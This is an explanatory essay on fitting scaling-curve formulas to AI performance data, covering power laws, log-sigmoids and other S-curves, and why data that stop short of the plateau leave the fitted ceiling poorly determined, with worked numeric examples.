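# Choosing a formula for a performance scaling curve when the data do not fix its ceiling

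## What a scaling curve is, and three meanings of its ceiling

A scaling curve is a graph of how a system's performance changes as the amount of some resource grows. In machine learning, the resource is usually computing power (compute for short), training data, or model size, which researchers measure by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Forecasters also draw scaling curves against calendar time. They fit a formula to the observed data and extend the curve to make predictions. Many of these formulas include a maximum score that the curve approaches but never passes. Two formulas can fit the same observations about equally well but give very different maximum scores.

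Researchers often call such a fitted curve a scaling law. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) warns against taking "law" literally. The regularities hold within one family of experiments, as long as the model architecture, training data mix, training procedure and test stay comparable across runs.

### Axes and measures

The horizontal axis shows the resource and the vertical axis shows the measure of performance. Some measures rise as a system improves, such as the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained large language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000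 mathematics problems kept out of the training set, with 16 attempts at each problem. Other measures fall as a system improves, such as a language model's loss, a penalty for poor prediction that is larger when the model gave less probability to the word that came next.

The asymptote of a fitted curve is the value it approaches as the resource grows without limit. For a rising curve it is a ceiling, written A, and for a falling curve it is a floor, written E. A floor can be above zero when the data are partly unpredictable. In text, for example, several continuations of a sentence are often reasonable, so no model can predict every next word with certainty. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) treats the floor as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain even with an infinitely large model and infinite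 data. *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) expects a floor of zero for models that learn the results of physics calculations, because such data contain no leftover randomness.

A pass rate is bounded between 0 and 1, so a rising curve of pass rates has to level off, either at 1 or somewhere below it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, publishes a measure without an upper bound, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which METR expects an AI agent to succeed half the time. Because task length has no upper limit, a curve of time horizons need not have an asymptote.

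Compute budgets differ by factors of thousands or millions, so researchers usually plot them on a logarithmic axis, where the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. If only the compute axis is logarithmic, a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. That line appears to flatten when it is redrawn on an ordinary axis, although it has no ceiling. A curve that seems to level off may therefore mean only that each further point takes more additional compute than the last.

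METR's chart has a linear time axis and a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line on it means exponential growth, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, could do tasks that take a human programmer about 4 minutes, and o1, from December 2024, could do 40-minute tasks. The vertical distance between them on the chart is the same as the distance from 40 minutes to 400.

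A straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes is a power law. A loss curve is straight on such a plot only after the researcher subtracts the floor, which leaves what *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) calls the excess loss. A tenfold increase in the resource multiplies the excess loss by 10^(−α), where α is the steepness of the line. Ten times the resource cuts the excess loss roughly in half when α = 0.3, but halving it takes about a million times the resource when α = 0.05. Zhao and Ren place the straight stretch between a plateau at small scale, where the model can do little better than guess, and the floor at large scale.

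In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. A gain of one point near the bottom of a test may represent much less progress than one near the top, or much more. If Lewis is right, the shape of a scaling curve depends partly on the measure used for its vertical axis, and a ceiling on the score does not show that the ability behind it has a ceiling.

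### Fitting and extrapolating

A formula, or functional form, is a family of curves that differ only in the values of their constants. One common family is score = A − D/C^B, where C is compute and A, B and D are the constants. Fitting means choosing the constants so that the curve passes as close as possible to the observed points. The gap between a point and the curve is called a residual. If a run scored 58% and the curve gives 57% at that scale, the residual is one percentage point. Researchers often calculate the fitting error by squaring the residuals and adding them up, then use a computer to search for the constants that make this sum smallest.

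*Ambiguous Fits* (2026) divides the fitting procedure into the family of curves, the fitting error, and the optimizer that searches for the constants. When several sets of constants reach the same fitting error, the optimizer determines which set the researcher gets and uses for prediction.

Interpolation means reading the curve between observed points, while extrapolation means reading it past the last one, as a forecast requires. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for one hour) and extrapolated it to 100,000. When they continued the run to check the forecast, the pass rate followed the extrapolated curve closely. Zhao generally recommends this kind of check, and also advises looking for patterns in the residuals, the gaps between the points and the curve. If the points lie above the curve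 at both ends and below it in the middle, the formula has the wrong shape, even if the gaps are small.

Small errors in the observations can become large ones in the forecast. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) works this out for the simplest case, a straight line fitted to runs spaced evenly on logarithmic axes. With five runs, an error in the middle one shifts the forecast by a fifth of that error at any distance. An error in the first or last run also tilts the line, so the forecast error grows as the forecast reaches further ahead. Estimating an asymptote means extrapolating to infinite scale. A longer run can test what a formula predicts for ten times the compute, but no run can test the asymptote directly.

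### The fitted ceiling, the method's limit and the test's maximum

"Ceiling" can mean the constant A in a fitted formula, the performance that one fixed method would reach with unlimited resources, or the highest score that a test allows.

A laboratory trains a model with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, and the model scores 40%, 52% and 58% on a test. The gains are 12 points and then 6. The laboratory fits the formula above, in which the gap to the ceiling shrinks by a fixed factor with each tenfold increase in compute. Here the factor is one half, so the remaining gains are 3 points, then 1.5, and so on, which add up to 6 and give a fitted ceiling of 64%. Suppose the gains in fact shrink more slowly than the formula assumes, and the method would level off at 75% with unlimited compute. The method's limit is then 75%. Suppose also that the answer key is wrong on 6 of the test's 100 questions.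 The test's maximum is then 94%, the score of a system that solved every question correctly.

The fitted curve in this example passes exactly through all three scores, but its ceiling is 11 points too low. A formula with three adjustable constants can match any three scores that rise by shrinking steps, so the exact match is no evidence that the formula is right.

Real fits can also produce a constant that differs from the method's true limit. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 observations of models trained on program code. The Chinchilla formula, named after a DeepMind language model, gave a loss floor of about 0.22. The Farseer formula gave a floor of zero and fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03% for Chinchilla. The models all came from one method, which has only one floor, so at least one of these estimates is wrong.

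A method's limit depends on everything that the experimenters hold fixed while the resource grows. Khatri and colleagues found that more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers and using a larger model also raised it. The effect of a single change depends on the rest of the method. In their final recipe, for example, the more precise arithmetic made little difference to the smaller model. "Unlimited resources" here means unlimited amounts of the one resource on the horizontal axis, so a ceiling in training compute for a model with 8 billion parameters does not apply to a model with 80 billion.

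A test can limit what is measurable even when the measure has no upper bound. METR estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks, and it needs a model to fail some of them to bound the model's ability from above. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest. METR put its horizon at about 12 hours, and Lee reports a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026) adds that estimates become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as models run through the tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. When a bounded test runs out of hard questions, scores flatten near the maximum, whereas METR's estimates become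 more uncertain, which can hide a slowdown or an acceleration equally well. In November, METR's update for the last quarter of the year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still described the capabilities as growing harder to measure.

### One fixed method, or the best system at each date

Each of Khatri and colleagues' curves follows one method as compute grows. METR's chart instead plots models' time horizons against their release dates, as foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. The leading points belong to different systems, which companies built with different methods, data and budgets. This is a frontier-over-time curve. The release date stands in for all the money, hardware and ideas that developers added over time, which are what improved the models.

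The ceiling of a fixed-method curve does not reveal the ceiling of the frontier curve, because reaching a method's ceiling is a reason to change the method. If the laboratory in the example hits its limit of 75% and then invents a method with a limit of 85%, the best score on record rises past 75%, even though the curve for each method flattens. A series of such replacements can keep the frontier curve rising steadily for years.

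An asymptote fitted to a frontier curve is a much stronger claim, because it covers every method that anyone will later invent and the resources that companies will be able to spend on them. If the curve flattens, the cause may be a shortage of new ideas, a halt in spending, or the test's maximum score, and the curve alone isn't enough to determine which.

The evidence for a frontier curve is also weaker, because a laboratory can repeat a fixed-method run, extend it, or change one ingredient at a time, but nobody can rerun the history of the frontier. Zhao's condition for a usable scaling law is that the method and data stay comparable from run to run. A frontier curve cannot meet this condition because it combines results from different methods and data. It may still predict well for a while, as long as developers keep improving their methods and adding resources at the same rate as before.

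### Who relies on the asymptote

Engineers use fixed-method curves to decide what to build. Khatri and colleagues compared ways of training and, where they could, kept the option with the higher fitted ceiling. When the ceilings were similar, they chose by efficiency. They relied on fitted ceilings because some methods that lead at small budgets fall behind at large ones, and running every candidate to its limit would take too much compute. A wrong ceiling can therefore lead to a wrong choice. If the laboratory in the example believed its 64% ceiling, it might drop a method that still had 17 points to gain.

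AI researchers, Wall Street investors and industry watchers search the frontier curve in METR's chart for signs that progress is slowing or speeding up, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers and chips in the hope that the line will keep rising. The Star's version of the article (2026) adds that chief executives have changed their companies' strategies because AI might one day replace entire departments, although the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can do. Foxphilip notes that the chart is also a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, which synthesizes research on AI's capabilities and risks. For an investor in a data center, the curve's value at infinity matters less than whether the curve bends before the building has paid for itself. Formulas with different asymptotes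 can also give different dates for that bend.

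## The candidate formulas and how each approaches its limit

The observed points constrain a curve only within the range they cover. Beyond that range, the formula determines its shape, so choosing a formula also means choosing whether and how the curve levels off. The common formulas look similar in the middle of a curve but differ at the ends, where the resource is very small or very large.

### Power laws and the log-linear form

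For a falling measure such as loss, the plain power law is

loss = b/C^c

where C is the resource, b is the loss at one unit of it, and c sets how fast the loss falls. Each tenfold increase in C divides the loss by 10^c, so the loss approaches zero without reaching it. At the other end, as C shrinks towards nothing, the formula gives a loss that grows without limit. For a rising measure the plain power law is score = b·C^c. It has no ceiling, so over a long range it can suit only a measure without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon.

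Adding a constant gives the power law with a floor, loss = E + b/C^c. *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022) describes this as perhaps the most commonly used form. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) traces it to a 1994 paper by Cortes and colleagues, who related a neural network's test error to the amount of training data.

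Turning the same curve upside down gives the power law with a ceiling, score = A − D/C^B. Here D is the gap to the ceiling at one unit of compute, and each tenfold increase in compute divides the gap by 10^B. For the laboratory in the earlier example, whose scores were 40%, 52% and 58%, the constants are A = 64, D = 24 and B ≈ 0.30. The ceiling is plausible, but the curve is implausible at low compute, giving a score of 16% at a tenth of a unit and −32% at a hundredth. Khatri and colleagues explain that researchers therefore usually apply a power law only above some threshold of compute and discard the points below it. Their own longest run produced only about 75 points to fit, too few to discard many.

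The log-linear form, score = a + s·ln C, has no limit at either end. It passes 100% at some finite amount of compute and drops below zero at another. It is nevertheless a close relative of the power law with a ceiling. Set A = a + s/B and D = s/B, and the power law becomes

score = a + s·(1 − C^(−B))/B

As B approaches zero, the fraction (1 − C^(−B))/B approaches ln C and the ceiling a + s/B goes to infinity. Over any limited range of C, a power law with a small B and a very high ceiling is therefore almost the same as a straight line in ln C, which has no ceiling.

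### The log-sigmoid and its two limits

A bounded score needs a limit at both ends, and the log-sigmoid, or Hill curve, has them:

score = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score, A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute needed for half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the ten curves that Khatri and colleagues list for their larger runs, A lies between 0.585 and 0.71, B between 1.09 and 2.44, and Cmid between about 1,700 and 11,300 GPU-hours.

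The score is R0 + (A − R0)·q, where q = 1/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B) is the share of the gain already made.

Far above the midpoint, (Cmid/C)^B is a small number. For any small number z, 1/(1 + z) is close to 1 − z, so

score ≈ R0 + (A − R0)·(1 − (Cmid/C)^B) = A − (A − R0)·Cmid^B/C^B

This is the power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B, where D = (A − R0)·Cmid^B. Khatri and colleagues use this derivation to show that the two formulas agree at high compute.

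A log-sigmoid that starts from zero passes exactly through the laboratory's three scores, with A = 61.75, B ≈ 0.46 and a midpoint at about 0.27 units of compute. The power law that approximates it, with D ≈ 33.6, is 12 points lower at 1 unit of compute, but only 2 points lower at 10 units and about a quarter of a point lower at 100 units. The log-sigmoid's ceiling of 61.75% is lower than the 64% from the power law that the laboratory fitted directly, although both curves fit the three scores exactly.

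Far below the midpoint, (Cmid/C)^B is a large number, and adding 1 to it makes little difference. The gain is then

score − R0 ≈ (A − R0)·(C/Cmid)^B

which is a plain rising power law that starts from R0. The same exponent B therefore appears at both ends. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies a small early gain by 10^B and divides a small late gap by 10^B. With B = 1.92, the value for Khatri and colleagues' final recipe, that factor is about 83.

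The curve is always S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute. On a linear compute axis, it is S-shaped only if B is greater than 1. Otherwise, it is steepest at the start and keeps flattening as compute grows.

### Why the middle looks like a straight line

The slope of the log-sigmoid against ln C is

(A − R0)·B·q·(1 − q)

The slope is small at both ends because q is close to 0 at the start and 1 − q is close to 0 near the ceiling. It is largest at the midpoint, where q(1 − q) = 1/4 and the slope is (A − R0)·B/4. Because the slope peaks there, the curvature is zero at the midpoint and small near it.

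Between 30% and 70% of the gain, q(1 − q) stays between 0.21 and 0.25, so the slope stays within 16% of its maximum. A straight line through the midpoint with the maximum slope misses the curve by about 1.2% of the total gain at the ends of this range. If the total gain is 50 percentage points, the difference is about 0.6 points, which random variation between runs can easily hide.

How much compute this stretch covers depends on B. Going from 30% to 70% of the gain takes about 5.4^(1/B) times the compute, which is 2.4 times for B = 1.92 and 30 times for B = 0.5. So a slowly rising log-sigmoid can look log-linear over more than a tenfold range of compute, and a forecaster who extends the line will predict steady gains just as the real curve begins to flatten.

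Plotting the log-odds of q on the vertical axis against ln C straightens the whole curve, because ln(q/(1 − q)) = B·(ln C − ln Cmid), which is a line with slope B. Rahman (2026), in *Notes on Reward Scaling Laws*, derives this for a reward that starts at zero and has a ceiling of 1. The method is less useful when the ceiling is unknown, because calculating q requires choosing a value for A first.

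### Symmetric and lopsided S-curves

The log-sigmoid is symmetric about its midpoint in log C, so the early rise determines how the curve levels off. The share of the gain made at one tenth of Cmid equals the share still missing at ten times Cmid, and the same holds for any other factor. If a method needs nine times the compute to go from 10% of its gain to 50%, the formula predicts that it will need another factor of nine to reach 90%, even if the method actually behaves differently.

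Other S-curves make different assumptions. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team measured how AI agents improved over at least 12 hours of work on each of 134 tasks, and fitted several formulas to the average score over time. The S-curves among them fitted almost equally well.

The log-probit form is score = A·Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where t is the time spent and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The constant μ is the logarithm of the midpoint, and σ sets how widely the rise is spread. This curve is also symmetric in log time, but it approaches its ceiling faster than the log-sigmoid. If a log-sigmoid with B = 1 and a log-probit have the same ceiling, midpoint and slope at the midpoint, then at ten times the midpoint the log-sigmoid is 9.1% below the ceiling and the log-probit is 7.5% below. At a hundred times the midpoint, the gaps are 1% and 0.2%. Each further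 tenfold increase in time divides the log-probit's gap by a larger factor than the one before.

A Gompertz curve in log time can be written as score = A·exp(−(T/t)^c), where T is the time at which the score reaches 37% of the ceiling A, and c sets the steepness. The curve is steepest at T on that axis, so most of the gain comes later. At first the score stays closer to zero than it would under any power law. Late in the curve the score is approximately A − A·(T/t)^c, so it approaches the ceiling as a power law, like the log-sigmoid.

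A Weibull curve, score = A·(1 − exp(−(t/λ)^β)), starts as a power law, A·(t/λ)^β. Plotted against log time, it is steepest at t = λ, where the score is 63% of the ceiling A. After that, the gap to the ceiling eventually closes faster than under any power law.

With β = 1 the Weibull curve becomes exponential saturation, score = A·(1 − exp(−t/λ)), in which every added hour shrinks the gap to the ceiling A by the same factor. Repeated independent attempts at one problem produce this curve. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 65% after 10 attempts and 99.997% after 100. A power law with a ceiling levels off far more slowly, because the gap shrinks by a constant factor only with each tenfold increase in the resource.

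The choice among these curves matters even when their early parts agree. Suppose each curve takes nine times as long to reach 50% of its ceiling as to reach 10%. The log-sigmoid and the log-probit then take nine times as long to reach 90% as to reach 50%, while the Gompertz curve takes about 31 times as long and the Weibull curve about 4 times.

*EdgeBench* proposes telling the curves apart by where they are steepest, which is near 50% of the ceiling for the symmetric forms, 37% for Gompertz and 63% for Weibull. Because these are shares of the ceiling, the test works only once the data already determine the ceiling fairly well.

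Alabdulmohsin and colleagues relax the symmetry with an extra constant, α. They wrote their formula for error rates, and for a rising score it reads

(A − score)/(score − R0)^α = k/C^B

With α = 0, the denominator is 1 and the formula is the power law with a ceiling. With α = 1, the ratio of the remaining gap to the gain already made is k/C^B, which is the log-sigmoid with k = Cmid^B. For other positive values of α, the early gain grows in proportion to C^(B/α) while the late gap shrinks in proportion to 1/C^B, so the early exponent no longer fixes the late one. This requires estimating one more constant. The formula gives the compute needed for a chosen score, so predicting a score from compute requires solving it numerically.

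They used an artificial classification problem to show why this flexibility is needed. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, so the error rate had a known floor of 20%. As the training data grew, the error first stayed near the level of random guessing, then fell quickly, and only then followed a power law towards the floor. The power law with a floor was accurate only when all the fitted points came from the last stage, whereas the formula with α was accurate even with the earlier points included.

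### The same curves against calendar time

The logistic curve, score = A/(1 + e^(−k(t − tmid))), is a log-sigmoid with the date t in place of the logarithm of compute. Its constants are the ceiling A, the date tmid at which the score is half of A, and the growth rate k. The score grows exponentially long before tmid, and the gap to the ceiling shrinks exponentially at the same rate long after it. A Gompertz curve against calendar time, A·exp(−e^(−k(t − t0))), also eventually approaches its ceiling exponentially, but it is steepest at 37% of the ceiling instead of 50%.

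If compute grows by a constant factor each year, a formula in compute can be rewritten as a formula in time. A log-sigmoid becomes a logistic curve, a power law with a ceiling becomes exponential saturation, and a log-linear curve becomes a straight line. For example, if compute grows fourfold a year and B = 0.5, the gap to a power law's ceiling halves every year. When spending slows, the curve against time flattens even though the curve against compute has not changed.

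### Power laws with bends

Every curve so far moves in one direction and levels off at most once, but some measured curves behave differently. In double descent, a model's error falls, rises, and then falls again as the model grows. On some tasks, performance hardly changes over a long range and then improves abruptly.

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues proposed the broken neural scaling law, a chain of power laws with smooth bends between them, which they adapted from astrophysics. With one bend it is

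y = a + b·x^(−c0)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c1·f)

where y is the measure of performance and x is the resource. The constant a is the limit, b sets the height of the curve, and c0 is the steepness of the first stretch. The bend lies at x = d. Well below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve follows the first power law. Well above d, the bracket contributes a factor of about (x/d)^(−c1), and the steepness becomes c0 + c1. A small f makes the bend sharp and a large f makes it gradual. Each further bend multiplies the expression by another bracket with its own three constants. Without any bends, the formula is the power law with a limit.

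The log-sigmoid is a special case of the broken form with one bend. If c0 = 0, the curve starts flat, and if f = 1/c1 as well, the formula becomes a + b/(1 + (x/d)^c1), a log-sigmoid with its midpoint at d. The log-sigmoid is symmetric because it ties the sharpness of the bend to the steepness after it, while the broken form lets the two vary independently.

The formula can follow any smooth curve if it has enough bends, but fitting it does not reveal a sharp bend well beyond the data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues found this when they trained small models to add four-digit numbers. The error began to fall much more steeply at around 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve accurately only with some points from 720 examples or more. They still needed points from at least 415 in a noiseless simulation, so more precise measurements of the earlier stretch would not have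 revealed the bend.

The current version, in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026), covers several resources at once. Earlier work used a sum such as loss = E + b1/x1^c1 + b2/x2^c2, where x1 is the model size and x2 the amount of data. With a model of fixed size and unlimited data, this loss levels off at E + b1/x1^c1, which is above E.

The unified form adds bends to these terms, as well as opposing terms for overfitting and for settings such as an excessive learning rate, both of which can make performance worse again. When only one resource varies, the curve is a broken power law. The formula also limits how bad performance can get, for example to the error rate of random guessing. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues build in this limit by combining a term Q with a worst value w as 1/(1/Q + 1/w), which is close to Q when Q is small and close to w when Q is large.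 If Q is a plain power law, b/x^c, the result is w/(1 + (w/b)·x^c), which is again a log-sigmoid.

Even with its added flexibility, the unified form does not always extrapolate accurately past a bend. On a task where a network shows no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps, it did so only when some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend.

The table counts the constants a forecaster has to estimate. "Per multiplication" means each time the resource grows by a given factor, such as ten.

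| Formula | Constants | Ceiling or floor | How it approaches the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain power law, b/C^c | 2 | Floor of zero; no ceiling if rising | Loss shrinks by a fixed factor per multiplication |
| Power law with a ceiling, A − D/C^B | 3 | Yes | Gap shrinks by a fixed factor per multiplication |
| Log-linear, a + s·ln C | 2 | No | Never levels off |
| Log-sigmoid | 3, or 4 with R0 | Yes | Like the power law with a ceiling, once far above the midpoint |
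| Logistic in time | 3 | Yes | Gap shrinks by a fixed factor per year in the end |
| Exponential saturation | 2 | Yes | Gap shrinks by a fixed factor per added unit |
| Weibull | 3 | Yes | Faster than any power law |
| Gompertz in log time | 3 | Yes | Like a power law in the end |
| Log-probit | 3 | Yes | Gap shrinks by a growing factor per multiplication |
| Formula with α | 4, or 5 with R0 | Yes | Like a power law, with a separate exponent for the early rise |
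| Broken power law | 3, plus 3 per bend | Yes, if the last stretch heads towards it | Like a power law after the last bend |
| Unified scaling law | Varies with resources and bends | Yes, at both ends | Like a sum of power laws near the best value |

### What the formulas imply about the unseen part

*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that a flat stretch at the end of the data can mean either that the curve has reached its final plateau or that its main improvement has not yet begun. A power law with a ceiling allows only the first, because it is steepest at the start and can only flatten. A log-sigmoid allows both, and the fit may settle on either.

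A broken power law extends its last segment indefinitely. If the data from a double-descent curve end while the error is rising, the formula predicts that the error will keep rising, although such curves usually turn down again. Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to extrapolate scaling curves from artificial examples, some of which included this later downturn. But when a curve was already improving, they did not have the network predict further bends, because almost anything could happen next. Their forecasts therefore also depend on the assumption that an improving curve continues its current trend.

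All the formulas with a ceiling treat it as constant. *EdgeBench* warns that this assumption can fail if longer work brings new parts of a task within an agent's reach, since the attainable score then rises during the run. The fitted ceiling may still describe the observed hours well, even if it is not a permanent limit.

The formula can also fail when scores are averaged over many questions, as most published scores are. An average of log-sigmoids is itself a log-sigmoid only if the individual curves have nearly the same midpoint and steepness. For example, half the questions on a test might have a midpoint at 1 unit of compute and the other half at 10,000, both with B = 1 and a ceiling of 100%. At 100 units, a model solves 99% of the easier half and 1% of the harder half. The average is 50%, and the curve is almost flat. A log-sigmoid fitted up to this point would put the ceiling near 50%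 instead of 100%.

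## Why data that stop short of the plateau do not fix the ceiling

A forecaster can choose the right formula and still get the ceiling badly wrong. If the data end while the score is still rising, a one-point error in a single score can move the fitted ceiling by ten points or more.

### Three scores and their ceilings

Take a second laboratory, whose model scores 0.30, 0.42 and 0.50 on a test after training with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute. The laboratory fits the power law with a ceiling, score = A − D/C^B, which again passes through all three scores exactly. Call the scores y1, y2 and y3. The gap to the ceiling shrinks by the same factor at each step, so

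(A − y2)/(A − y1) = (A − y3)/(A − y2)

Multiplying out and solving for A gives

A = (y1·y3 − y2²)/(y1 + y3 − 2·y2)

The numerator is 0.1500 − 0.1764 = −0.0264 and the denominator is 0.80 − 0.84 = −0.04, so A = 0.66. This formula is called Aitken extrapolation, and it works for any three runs whose compute grows by equal factors.

For a log-sigmoid that starts from R0 = 0, 1/score = 1/A + (Cmid^B/A)/C^B. The reciprocal of the score therefore follows a power law that falls towards a floor of 1/A, so putting 1/y1, 1/y2 and 1/y3 into the same formula gives 1/A. For these scores, the ceiling A is 0.57.

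The table keeps the first two scores and changes only the last one.

| Last score | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the log-sigmoid, R0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.67 |

Changing the last score by three points moves the power law's ceiling by 43 points, to above 100%, which is impossible for a share of correct answers. If the last score were 0.54, the two gains would be equal and the curve would be a straight line with no ceiling.

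Random error in the test could produce all of these scores. The standard error of a share p of correct answers on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 0.016 for 1,000 questions at 50%. Each last score in the table is within 1.3 standard errors of 0.50. The other scores have errors too, and an error in the middle one affects the ceiling most. If the middle score were 0.41 instead of 0.42, the power law's ceiling would be 0.91.

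The reason for this sensitivity is easier to see when the formula contains the two gains, g1 = 0.12 and g2 = 0.08:

A = y3 + g2²/(g1 − g2)

Every prediction beyond the last score depends on g1 − g2, the amount by which the gains have slowed, which is only 0.04 here. If the laboratory draws 1,000 fresh questions for each model, the standard error of g1 − g2 is about 0.038, almost as large as the slowdown. Even if the three scores are the models' true rates, about one in seven repetitions of the test would show no slowdown and so give no ceiling. Using the same questions for all three models reduces the error somewhat, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together.

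### Where the ceiling enters the curve

A constant is identifiable if the data can pin it down, given the formula. Far below its midpoint, the log-sigmoid is close to the rising power law

R0 + K·C^B, where K = (A − R0)/Cmid^B

Early data can fix B, from how steeply the gain rises, and K, from how large the gain is. But A appears only inside K, together with the midpoint Cmid. Doubling A − R0 and multiplying Cmid by 2^(1/B) leaves K unchanged.

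For example, suppose two curves start from zero with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint at 100 units of compute, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a midpoint at 200. At 10 units the scores are 3.6% and 3.8%. At 100 units they are 20% and 27%, and at 1,000 units they are 36% and 67%. A forecaster with data only up to 10 units would need to measure a difference of about 0.2 percentage points to choose between them.

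The same problem appears in calendar time. A logistic curve grows at the rate

k·y·(1 − y/A)

where y is its current value. The growth term, k·y, would produce exponential growth by itself, and the damping term, 1 − y/A, slows it down. When y has reached a tenth of the ceiling, the damping term has fallen from 1 to 0.90. With a ceiling twice as high, it would have fallen to 0.95. Finding the ceiling therefore means measuring whether the relative growth rate has dropped by 10% or by 5%, which is difficult with noisy data. Growth data contain little information about damping, and data from near the ceiling likewise contain little information about the early growth.

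*Distinguishing logistic curves* illustrates this by comparing the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose ceiling is 1, with the exponential 0.51·e^(0.69x), which has no ceiling. Up to the logistic curve's midpoint at x = 0, the two differ by less than 0.02, or 2% of the ceiling. If the data stop at a quarter of the ceiling, the exponential 0.64·e^(0.85x) stays within about 0.004 of the logistic curve. Past the midpoint the curves separate quickly, and at x = 1 the first exponential is above the logistic curve's ceiling.

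These comparisons assume that the damping term has the form 1 − y/A, but a forecaster rarely knows its form. If growth has slowed by 1%, the ceiling is 100 times the current value with the logistic damping term, but only 10 times the current value if the damping term is 1 − (y/A)². If the cause of the slowdown does not operate early on, the early data contain no information about it. For example, the late buyers of a new technology may behave quite differently from the enthusiasts who bought it first.

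If the formula is known and only its constants are missing, perfect measurements would be enough to find them. Three exact values, for example, determine a logistic curve. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found that the ceiling of a logistic growth model was identifiable from early and middle data, but with an extremely wide confidence region. So a constant can be identifiable in principle but too uncertain to use.

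### A long valley of near-equal fits

We can check how well the data determine a ceiling by fixing A at some value, finding the best D and B, recording the fitting error, and repeating for other values of A. For the three scores above, least-squares fitting gives the following results.

| Ceiling A | D | B | Fitted scores | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.299, 0.424, 0.497 | 0.004 |
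| 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.300, 0.420, 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.302, 0.415, 0.503 | 0.005 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.303, 0.412, 0.505 | 0.008 |
| None (log-linear) | – | – | 0.307, 0.407, 0.507 | 0.013 |

Every one of these curves, including the straight line, passes within one standard error of every score.

As A rises, D rises by almost the same amount, because their difference is the score at 1 unit of compute, which the data fix at about 0.30. Meanwhile, B falls, so the curve approaches the higher ceiling more slowly. Statisticians call such constants correlated, meaning that an error in one comes with compensating errors in the others. Changing A alone ruins the fit, but changing all three constants together in this way barely affects the fitting error.

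*Improvements to the Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm for nonlinear least-squares minimization* (2012) describes this landscape, for least-squares problems in general, as narrow, winding canyons surrounded by plateaus. The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a standard fitting method, slows down inside the canyons. On the plateaus it can fail through parameter evaporation, in which the constants drift towards infinity. *Skaling* (2026) reports the same difficulty in fitting the loss of language models. The other constants shift to offset a change in the floor, which leaves wide valleys of nearly identical fits. The certified search in *Ambiguous Fits* bounds the predictions of all the near-optimal fits in such a valley.

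When researchers repeat the procedure in the table for many values of A and plot how well each one fits, they get a profile likelihood. A sharp peak means the data determine the constant, and a flat top means they do not. *Optimal experiment design for practical parameter identifiability and model discrimination* (2025) found flat tops for the constants of a logistic model, then simulated temporarily changing the ceiling, as a biologist might by changing the food supply. Changing it early did little to sharpen the profiles, because the ceiling hardly affects growth at that stage. Changing it later worked better, as long as the change lasted long enough to produce data.

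### More points or a wider range

More measurements in the same range reduce the random error, but only slowly. With 1,000 independent questions per run, the standard error of the power law's ceiling in the three-score example is roughly 0.24. Halving that error takes four times as many questions at each scale.

Spreading the runs over a wider range of compute is more effective. Suppose the scores do follow the power law with A = 0.66, and the laboratory trains at 1, 100 and 10,000 units instead of 1, 10 and 100. The scores would be 0.30, 0.50 and 0.59. The gain would shrink by 0.11, from 0.20 to 0.09, instead of by 0.04, and the standard error of the ceiling would drop to about 0.07. To get the same precision in the old range, the laboratory would need more than 12 times as many questions for each model. However, testing is usually much cheaper than training, and the largest run in the wider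 range uses 100 times as much compute, so the laboratory may be able to afford only the extra questions.

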